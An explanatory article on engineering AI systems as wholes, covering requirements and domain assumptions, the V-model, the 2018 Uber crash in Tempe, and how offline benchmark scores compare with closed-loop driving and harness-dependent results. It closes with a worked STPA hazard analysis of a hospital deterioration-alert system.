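# Engineering AI systems as wholes: sensors, users and the environment of use

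## The model, the system around it and the place where it is used

Systems engineering deals with how the many parts of a product, such as an aircraft or a power station, work together. AI systems engineering is the same work on products in which at least one part has learned its behaviour from data. That part, called a model, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a large set of examples. A model on its own is of little use. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* gives the example of a transcription service, where the speech model needs a page for uploading audio, storage for the queue, a payment service and monitoring before a customer can buy a transcript.

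An automatic brake for pedestrians has higher stakes and is simple enough to follow from end to end. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use a simplified version with two parts in *From Failure to Alignment*. A learned detector finds pedestrians in the sensor data, and a braking controller written in ordinary deterministic code decides whether to brake.

### One frame, from the street to the brakes

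Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk and a man steps off the kerb ahead of it. A camera behind the windscreen records him in one frame, a grid of coloured points. Pre-processing code shrinks the frame and corrects its brightness. The model then turns the grid into a list of rectangles, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The man's rectangle might be labelled "pedestrian" and score 0.83. Post-processing code merges overlapping rectangles, drops those that score below a threshold and estimates how far away the man is. The model, the code on either side of it and the processor that runs them make up the *learned component*. An engineer can change this component's output without changing the model. For example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would remove the man from the output.

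The controller compares the distance with a fixed limit and, if the man is closer than that, sends a command to the brakes. Hydraulic pressure builds. The driver, who may have been looking at the radio, feels the car dip and either leaves the pedals alone or presses the accelerator in surprise, which in many cars overrides the braking. The camera, learned component, controller, hydraulics and driver are all part of the *overall system*, which consists of everything the manufacturer delivers and the people who operate it.

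The *operating context* is the car's surroundings, including the wet or dry asphalt, the street lamp that is out, the van at the kerb, the lorry following too closely and the man. Nobody on the project builds any of these, but they all affect whether the car hits him.

The training data, training programs and simulators stay with the developer. Pfrommer, Usländer and Beyerer (2022), in *KI-Engineering*, call them enabling systems and do not count them as part of the overall system. But if the operator retrains the model during maintenance, the training programs are also in use and count as part of the product.

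### What has to be true for the brake to work

The word "system" can mean the hardware and software alone, the hardware and software plus whatever they touch directly, or all of these plus the users and surroundings. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, avoided the word for that reason. They used *machine* for the hardware and software to be built, and *environment* for the part of the world in which people will feel the machine's effects. In the brake, the machine is the camera, the learned component and the controller. The driver and the hydraulics are part of the overall system, but they belong to the environment because the machine's builders have to work with them as they are.

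In this scheme, a requirement is a statement about the environment only. Zave has said that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". This creates a difficulty because the machine usually has no direct access to what the requirement is about.

Jackson and Zave's example is a turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins inserted. The controlling computer receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the mechanism. It receives no signal when a visitor enters, so a programmer cannot implement the requirement directly. However, every entry follows a push, one for one, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. The programmer can use these two facts to restate the requirement in terms of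 coins, pushes and locks. The restated requirement is a specification, which may mention only events that the computer shares with the world, constrain only those that the computer controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

The general relation, which Bennaceur and colleagues take from Zave and Jackson, is

D, S ⊨ R

where D stands for the domain assumptions (things true of the world whatever the machine does), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The sign ⊨ means "entails": in every situation in which D and S are both true, R is true as well. About situations in which D is false the relation is silent.

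Some made-up but realistic numbers show what this amounts to for the brake.

- R: the car does not hit a pedestrian in its path.
- S: once a pedestrian in view is 20 m away or less, the machine commands full braking within 0.3 seconds.
- D: a pedestrian in the path is visible by the time the car is 20 m away; full braking takes 8 m/s off the speed every second; the car is doing at most 50 km/h (13.9 m/s); and the driver does not interfere.

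The car covers 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 m before the brakes act. It then needs 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 m to stop. The total is about 16 m, which leaves nearly 4 m to spare, so R follows from D and S.

If the man steps out from behind the van when the car is 10 m away, the machine still meets its specification and brakes within 0.3 seconds. Only 5.8 m of road remain by then, and the car hits him at about 36 km/h. If he is in plain view but wet leaves on the road mean that braking slows the car by only 5 m/s every second, the car hits him at about 21 km/h. In both cases the detector made no error, the code had no bug, and the machine would have passed any test against S.

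Aviation has a well-known parallel. Lufthansa Flight 2904 ran off a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993, and Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, set the case out for students in the same form. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after touchdown, should be available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification made it available exactly when a sensor detected pulses from the wheels. To get from one to the other, the designers had to assume that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, and that the sensor picks this up. On standing water a tyre can slide without turning. (The classroom version simplifies the aircraft's real logic, which also depended on the load on the landing gear.)

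An assumption can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a door lock that uses passwords. It keeps strangers out of an office where people remember their passwords and keep them private, but the same software gives no protection in a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them.

Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three remedies for when R fails. The engineer can change S, for example by using different training data or making the car brake earlier. The stakeholders can restate R so that it captures more exactly what they need. Or the team can revise D by writing down an unstated assumption, which narrows the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work. The simulated failures in their study, which involved child pedestrians and heavy fog among other things, called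 for different remedies. The researchers took extreme fog as a sign that the team had defined D too loosely. Revising D is the easiest of the three on paper, but it protects pedestrians only if a sensor, a rule or a driver then keeps the car out of the fog.

### Verification, validation and the V-model

Engineers divide the checking of a system into verification and validation. In the usual short form, verification is checking that they built the system right, and validation is checking that they built the right system. Easterbrook splits each in two, which makes it clearer who has to do what:

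1. Does the program, on its computer, satisfy the specification?
2. Does the specification satisfy the requirements, if the domain assumptions hold?
3. Did the team find all the relevant requirements?
4. Did the team find all the relevant domain assumptions?

Numbers 1 and 2 are verification. For the brake, engineers would settle the first on a test bench, and the second is the stopping-distance arithmetic above. Easterbrook considers the first check wholly objective, and says it could even be automated, if the specification is precise enough. Numbers 3 and 4 are validation. Somebody working on the third would notice that R omits something everybody wants, which is that the car should not brake violently for a plastic bag when a lorry is behind it. Somebody working on the fourth would discover the van and the leaves. A team cannot calculate whether its list of assumptions is complete, so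 people have to go and look at the streets.

The V-model arranges these checks into a plan of work. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes it as the historical standard for rigorous development. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from requirements to design, dividing the system into subsystems and writing a specification for each. For a car, "do not hit pedestrians" becomes "stop within 20 m", which is then translated into time limits, in milliseconds, for detection and for hydraulic pressure. Engineers build the parts at the bottom of the V, then work up the right arm, testing the parts, the assembled subsystems and finally the whole car, each against the matching level on the left. The method is attractive for safety work because it exposes errors early, and a mistake in the requirements costs far more to repair once the hardware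 exists.

Even for conventional products, the V-model poorly captures the part people play in causing and preventing harm, as the National Academies committee notes. For example, it has no obvious place for the driver who stamps on the accelerator. The committee notes the same weakness in DevOps, the newer practice of developing, releasing and monitoring in a continuous cycle.

### Where a component that learns from examples fits badly

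The left arm ends in written specifications, but nobody has one for a pedestrian detector. The input is a grid of numbers, and no engineer can define a person's presence in the picture in terms of those numbers. The National Academies committee describes the specification for each learning component as a set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Its users have to trust that an input between two examples will get an output between those examples' outputs, and the committee warns that this is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

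Training on data also makes knowledge of the environment harder to inspect. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defined a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. All that knowledge is in D, where people can read and dispute it. A trained model takes in knowledge of the environment from its training data, without anyone writing it down. The National Academies report gives the example of a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. "Bears stand in snow" had become a domain assumption of the product without anyone on the team making it.

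AI also disrupts the order of work. To divide a safety target among subsystems, engineers need to know roughly what each can deliver, but Pfrommer and colleagues point out that engineers often can't measure an AI method's performance until they have built enough of it to test. Meanwhile, other teams are designing brakes and housings around a guess. The data may also come late if the machine that would produce them is still being developed. The National Academies report offers learning curves as a partial remedy. Engineers train models on increasing amounts of data, plot accuracy against the amount, and extrapolate to estimate how much data a given accuracy would require. But this means training models during the design phase, while the V puts training at the bottom, after design.

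On the right arm of the V, Easterbrook's first check no longer has a yes-or-no result. The National Academies committee writes that formal proof does not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Testing gives an error rate on a sample, and how well that rate predicts errors on the street depends on how closely the sample resembles conditions there. The committee concludes that nobody can check before deployment whether a novelty detector will raise an alarm at anything unlike the training data, because the test would need examples of things no one has yet encountered. Where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, the team must also keep collecting data and retraining for as long as the product is in service, a task the V does not include.

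Even so, specialists have not abandoned the V-model. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends looking for new processes that keep three of the V-model's strengths: the decomposition of the system, a clear system boundary, and consistency between verification and validation. The National Academies committee keeps the V but changes what happens in each phase. Requirements start from a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, with data and accuracy targets for each. The verification team writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. The committee also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, and treats close agreement among them as a sign that the requirements are valid.

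### From Ramo to the National Academies

The idea of engineering a system as a whole is older than machine learning. Systems engineering developed around large projects such as NASA's Apollo missions, when products became too big for any one specialist to oversee. Simon Ramo, an American aerospace engineer, defined it as "the design of the whole as distinguished from the design of the parts". Pfrommer and colleagues, working at a research centre in Karlsruhe with a focus on factories and transport, quote him in their 2022 proposal for a discipline of AI systems engineering.

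They started from the observation that many industrial applications of AI did well as proofs of concept but never made it into long-term use. They attribute this partly to nobody having applied Ramo's view to AI. Researchers reported success on fixed benchmark data, and the rest of the product came later or not at all. The problems they list are mundane. Operators who feel they have lost control push back. Workers who used to change a setting by hand must now also enter it on a screen. When they skip this step, performance drops and nobody can trace why. After some years, the people who understood the model have left the company.

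This diagnosis is based on experience, and the article contains no count of failed projects or comparison with projects run differently. It does agree with what practitioners told Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022), who interviewed 45 of them for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* about how data scientists and software engineers work together. Most of the difficulties they described concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process. Researchers can learn from such interviews which problems people run into, but not how many projects would have survived if someone had designed the system as a whole.

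Pfrommer and colleagues also asked what turns a practice into a discipline. They identified six features of a discipline from the history of fields such as electrical and software engineering: a systematic theory, established tools, established processes, standards, professional training and professional societies. They said their own centre was too regional to count as a professional society.

The 2025 National Academies report makes a similar demand on safety grounds. It describes the state of physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid at the end of 2024, and doesn't cover chatbots. Its summary compares the best image classifier the committee cites, which is 97.0% correct on a standard benchmark, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts errors per picture and the second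 has no unit, but no choice of unit would close the gap. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close it either, and that engineers must meet the target with systems whose learned parts individually fall short of it. It calls for "a new engineering discipline" that draws on both machine learning and safety engineering, so three years after the Karlsruhe proposal, a national committee still saw the discipline as something to be created.

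The most recent review, the *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) in the United States, focuses more on practice. It recommends that testers go beyond fixed performance scores and deliberately search for conditions that break a system's safety assumptions. It also treats fallbacks, alerts and the means of disabling a model as engineering elements that an auditor can trace.

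## Why the whole system has to be the unit of design

The National Academies committee asks for systems that are safer than their learned parts. This is possible only if a system's safety is something other than the sum of its parts' reliability. The argument for this comes from safety engineering and has four steps.

1. Harm occurs in the world. A wrong label in a detector's output hurts nobody until brakes, a driver or a doctor act on it.
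2. Whether an error does harm depends on interactions among the parts, and between the parts and their surroundings. If a detector misses a man for one frame when he is 80 m away, the next frame puts it right. If he is only just beyond the car's stopping distance, the same miss can mean a collision.
3. Parts that each meet their specification can combine into an accident. Each specification takes the behaviour of the other parts for granted, and it may be nobody's job to check that these assumptions agree.
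4. A score for the model therefore cannot establish that the system is safe.

A score can still be good evidence, even though it isn't proof. Only experiments can show how much a better model improves the system around it, and researchers have run some, mostly on driving.

### Safety as an emergent property

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, is the best-known defender of the claim that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts works properly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies her work to AI. The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the car industry. AUC is a common score for how well a classifier separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

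Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, which Kroll and colleagues define as one that has a short description for the whole system but an unwieldy one for the parts. For example, "The car stops before it reaches the man" describes the whole system in one sentence. An engineer specifying the same thing for the detector alone would have to list how late and how wrong its output may be for every speed, road surface, braking force and reaction of the driver. This is because safety depends on interactions, which a description of one part leaves out.

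An accident can therefore happen without a broken part. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. In American health care, a learned model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the severity of the illness. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped them.

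Kroll and colleagues say that most current work on AI safety deals with parts of a system, such as benchmarks for bias or alignment, tests of robustness, and filters on a model's output. They think this work is necessary but insufficient, because "reliability is not safety". They say the same applies to a large general-purpose model that does nearly everything itself, since treating it as one component only lumps together many components, inputs and human decisions.

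Their evidence is a collection of disasters. It can show that sound parts are not always enough, but not how often this is the problem, because nobody records the accidents that good parts prevented. They also leave open whether STAMP, Leveson's method of analysis, applies to components that engineers specify by example. STAMP represents a system as layers of control, from regulators and managers down to operators and machines, and analysts use it to look for ways the system could reach a hazardous state.

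### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The main source, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the final seconds from the car's logs.

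The car carried a laser scanner (lidar) on its roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The logs show no sensor fault, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed to the crash. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m from her and travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
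|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and stationary, alternating | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round her |
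| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alarm, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but the way it predicted movement also contributed to the crash. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. So for four seconds, as the sensors tracked her across the road, the software predicted either that she was standing still or that she was moving along the next lane. A correct label alone might not have been enough, because the engineers had given pedestrians no goal of crossing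 away from a crosswalk. The software could have predicted the crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

The braking rules then took effect. Uber's engineers had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision needed more than that, the software held off braking for one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if it could still prevent the collision within the caps. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

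The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, which is enough to work out roughly what each rule cost. Police found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, and at that rate, starting at once, it would have stopped a metre or two short of her. At 7 m/s² it would have hit her at about 28 km/h. With the cap on build-up as well, the speed at impact would have been about 56 km/h. In fact it was 63 km/h. (Real brakes take a moment to build pressure, so the first two figures are somewhat too favourable.)

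The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements with the factory brake on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

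That left the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down at the centre console 34% of the time. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. According to the NTSB, the street lighting was good enough for her to see the woman, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

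Her managers had set up the testing so that much depended on her attention. Until the previous autumn, each test car had carried two people. After a tablet simplified note-taking, Uber cut this to one, which let it run more cars. An inward-facing camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video unless someone had reported a problem. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it with motorised dummies, but another part of the company had designed software that did not include such crossings among a pedestrian's possible goals.

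The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Kroll and colleagues object to putting the operator first. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. However, they weaken their case by describing the victim as a bicyclist whom the system failed to recognise, because the sensors had detected her in ample time and the car failed to act.

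Both verdicts fit the relation D, S ⊨ R from the previous section. "The operator is watching the road" was a domain assumption, and the braking rules were safe only if it held. It was false for a third of the trip. The operator was at fault for that, and so were the managers who had cameras to check the assumption but seldom used them.

The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of sound parts making an unsafe whole, because the classifier was wrong and the operator broke a rule against using phones. But the discarded positions, the one-second pause, the braking caps and the disabled factory brake all worked as their designers intended. Most also had a sensible reason, since a test car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there endangers whoever is behind it.

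The factory brake also bears on an old dispute in safety research. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that extra safeguards make a system more complex and so create new ways to fail. Two computers issuing conflicting commands to the same brakes is the kind of failure he had in mind. Leveson replies, according to Kroll and colleagues, that a safeguard helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority in which circumstances, so that both braking systems could run together.

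### How well model scores predict driving

If a score is evidence rather than proof, the quality of that evidence matters. In offline testing, engineers score a model on recorded data, which its outputs can't change. Closed-loop testing lets the model drive, usually in a simulator, so each action affects what it encounters next.

Codevilla and colleagues reported in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. In 2019 and 2021, Haq and colleagues found that closed-loop tests exposed many safety violations that offline tests had missed. The steering networks and some of the offline measures in these experiments have long been obsolete.

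In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch (2026) repeated the comparison for current planners, the programs that decide where a car should go next. They used published results and ran no tests of their own. They first looked at the traditional offline measure, the distance between the path a planner proposes and the path the human driver took. Among seven planners, this distance had no reliable relation to closed-loop driving (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the candidates in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and drove second worst.

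They then turned to a newer offline benchmark, NAVSIM, which takes a planner's proposed path for the next four seconds and checks it against rules:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A serious violation of either reduces the score to zero. TTC measures the time to a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures the car's progress. The closed-loop benchmark, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score for each route is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light.

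Wang and colleagues found eight planners with results on both.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | No collision (NC) | Closed-loop driving score | Routes without infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 42% |
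| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90 (p = 0.002), much higher than for the traditional measure. The two benchmarks disagree on the order of three of the 28 pairs of planners. The correlation is only 0.45 for the collision measure alone and 0.83 for progress.

The 0.45 correlation is limited evidence. It relates the offline collision measure to the overall driving score, not to closed-loop collisions, so the offline measure may still predict collisions well. Seven of the eight planners are also within 0.8 points of each other on the offline measure, which makes them hard to rank, and with only eight planners a correlation of this size could easily be chance.

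The 0.90 correlation also needs care because it comes from only eight planners. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The three pairs that the two scores rank differently are all among the five planners with the best NAVSIM scores, and the correlation for those five alone is 0.6. A team choosing a planner would be choosing among the best, where the offline score helps least. These disagreements are also uncertain, since a single planner's driving score varies by about 5 points between runs and the disputed pairs differ by 6 to 9. Wang and colleagues also found that several simpler formulas, including just DAC plus EP, did exactly as well as the full one, so eight planners are too few to tell a good formula from a mediocre one.

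### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In offline tests, the other road users follow a recording whatever the car does. If the planner cuts in front of a van, the van carries on as it did in the recording. In closed-loop simulation, the van may brake or swerve, and the planner has to deal with the result. For the same reason, timid driving looks better offline than it should. A planner that keeps well away from everyone scores highly over four seconds, but it may never find a gap in traffic that responds to it.

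Errors also accumulate in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds, this lowers its progress score by about 2%. Over a whole route, the car misses a green light, waits through the red, falls behind schedule and may run out of time. Steering errors accumulate too. A small drift gives the model a view of the road slightly unlike anything in its training data, which makes its next output more likely to be wrong. Bench2Drive also needs code to turn the proposed path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and that code introduces its own errors, whereas NAVSIM scores the path itself.

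Of the eight planners, SafeDrive's ranking differs most between the offline and closed-loop benchmarks. It has the best offline results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but comes only fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, which they say leads to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. This explanation is partly doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the driving score in their comparison reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. They offer the accumulation of small errors only as a candidate explanation, since they had published scores but no recordings of the drives.

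The closed-loop score isn't a measure of safety either. Running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70), a slightly larger penalty than the one for hitting a pedestrian. People chose these penalties, and a city council might choose different ones.

### One model with two scores

In driving, the closed loop changes the test as well as the software. A language model's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closer to a controlled comparison. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by trial and error. The model plays through a program called a harness, which passes it each game state, returns its move to the game and determines what it can remember.

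ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for what was then OpenAI's newest model. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% with a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. Those scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it moves, but at the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness.

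OpenAI had already found the cause in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

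OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran Astra itself and publishes both figures. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, which is reasonable as long as nobody mixes scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% did mix them, and TNW admits that its own coverage had made the same mistake.

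These results show that a "model score" can depend heavily on a few lines of ordinary software, so a buyer who installs the model in other software has no particular reason to expect the published score. Because puzzle games with fixed rules can't hurt anyone, the results are not evidence about accidents.

### Could a good enough model make system design unnecessary?

There is a serious case for improving the model and expecting the whole system to benefit. The correlation of 0.90 suggests that planners with better offline scores mostly drive better. Wang and colleagues also cite researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, who found that within one family of models, offline error and closed-loop failures both fall predictably as data and computing power grow.

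End-to-end learning takes the idea further by using a single network to go from sensor data to a planned path, with no hand-written stages for labelling objects and predicting their movements. Such a network has no rule that discards an object's past positions when its label changes, so it could not fail in exactly the way Uber's software did. Uber's own simulation also gives the objection some support. With software from September 2018, the car would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But that software also contained new hand-written rules for keeping past positions and for expecting people to cross anywhere, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from changes to the rest of the system.

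The evidence does not fully support the objection. Wang and colleagues note that Waymo's curve does not hold across different kinds of model, and a team that replaces one design with another is making that kind of comparison. The best of their eight planners, all recent end-to-end designs, finished 70% of its simulated routes without an infraction, although its offline collision score was 98.5. These are research programs, not commercial fleets, so the 70% does not settle how well end-to-end driving works in general, but it does show that a planner can score well offline and still drive poorly. A buyer could use even a perfect rank correlation only to tell which planner is better, not whether any of them is good enough.

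However good the network is, someone still has to decide how hard the car may brake when a detection is uncertain, whether a second system may overrule the first, on which roads and in what weather the car may drive, and who monitors it. In Tempe, a perfect detector would probably have saved the woman's life, but it would not have changed the rule against braking hard to soften a collision. That rule could still matter if a child ran out from between parked cars and even a perfect detector left the car only one second to react. A better model also doesn't always improve the car, since a larger detector may be more accurate but take longer to run, which makes the car brake later.

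A team with several candidate models has good reason to test those with higher offline scores in the closed loop first. But a high offline score doesn't justify skipping the closed-loop test, because SparseDriveV2 drove better than DriveSuprim, which had the best offline score of the eight models.

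## Describing the operating context and the hazards

Uber's engineers left crossings away from crosswalks out of their software, although the company's own operators met them routinely. Someone could have written that fact down before anyone trained a model. Collecting such facts is the first task in engineering the whole system, and a team can do it in six steps:

1. State what the system is for and which losses it must avoid.
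2. Draw a boundary around the system, to separate what the team can change from what it has to accept.
3. List the users, the bystanders and the connected systems.
4. Find the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm.
5. Write the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system should work.
6. Record each domain assumption, with an owner and a way to notice that it has failed.

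Teams usually go through the list more than once, because a hazard found in step 4 often reveals a user missing from step 3.

A made-up hospital alert system can serve as an example. Every 15 minutes, a model reads the latest vital signs and blood results of each adult on the general wards and estimates whether the patient is deteriorating, for instance from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, ordinary software sends an alert to the phone of the patient's nurse, who goes to the bedside and calls a doctor if necessary.

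### Losses, boundary and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives detailed instructions for the first four steps. STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, is a way of finding hazards and their causes that builds on Leveson's STAMP.

A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, which can include lost money or a failed mission as well as deaths. It shouldn't name a cause such as "brake failure". The hospital might choose three:

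- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting harm that timely treatment would have prevented.
- L-2: Unnecessary treatment harms a patient.
- L-3: Other patients go without care while staff answer alerts.

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the parts the designers have some control over. At a nuclear power station, engineers can't control the wind and may have no say in where the nearest town is, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes, so the hazard is the escape. For a hospital that builds its own alert system, the phones, the staff rota and the alert rules are inside the boundary, while the infections are outside.

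The users are the nurses and doctors, and the connected systems include the patient record, the laboratory and the phone network. The patient in the next bed is a bystander, who waits when her nurse leaves to answer the alert. A team could easily overlook her because the alert contains no data about her.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. It must also be a state that the team wants to prevent altogether. "Aircraft in flight" fails this test, since an airline can't do without it. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means, and they suggest having no more than seven to ten. Three will do here:

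- H-1: A patient's recorded measurements show deterioration, and no nurse or doctor assesses the patient within 30 minutes. [L-1]
- H-2: Staff treat a patient for a condition the patient does not have. [L-2]
- H-3: Nurses receive more alerts than they can answer. [L-1, L-3]

"The model misses a case of sepsis" isn't on the list because it is only one of many possible causes of H-1. A team that started from that cause would examine the model closely and might never examine the phones.

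### One control loop, step by step

In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst chooses the losses, boundary and hazards. In the second, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Each controller has rules for choosing its commands and a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. In a person, this is a mental model. The analyst can find some flaws from the drawing alone, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part.

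In the hospital, managers set the rota, doctors instruct nurses, and nurses look after patients. The alert software sends alerts to the nurse and gets back the patient's measurements from the record and a signal when the nurse presses "acknowledge". An alert could be classed as information rather than a command, because Leveson and Thomas associate control with authority and the software has no authority over a nurse. They say that confusing the two rarely affects the results, because the fourth step also looks at missing and late information.

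The third step is to find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which the analyst considers in turn.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the alert |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software sends no alert when a patient's measurements show deterioration and nobody has assessed the patient. [H-1] |
| Given | The software sends an alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating for the same problem. [H-3] |
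| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software sends the alert more than 15 minutes after the measurements reach the record. [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software stops repeating the alert when the patient's measurements show deterioration and nobody has assessed the patient. [H-1] |

Each entry names the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances must be the actual ones, even if the software's records differ. Reversing an entry turns it into a constraint. For example, the last row becomes "The software must not stop repeating the alert until a nurse or doctor has assessed the patient."

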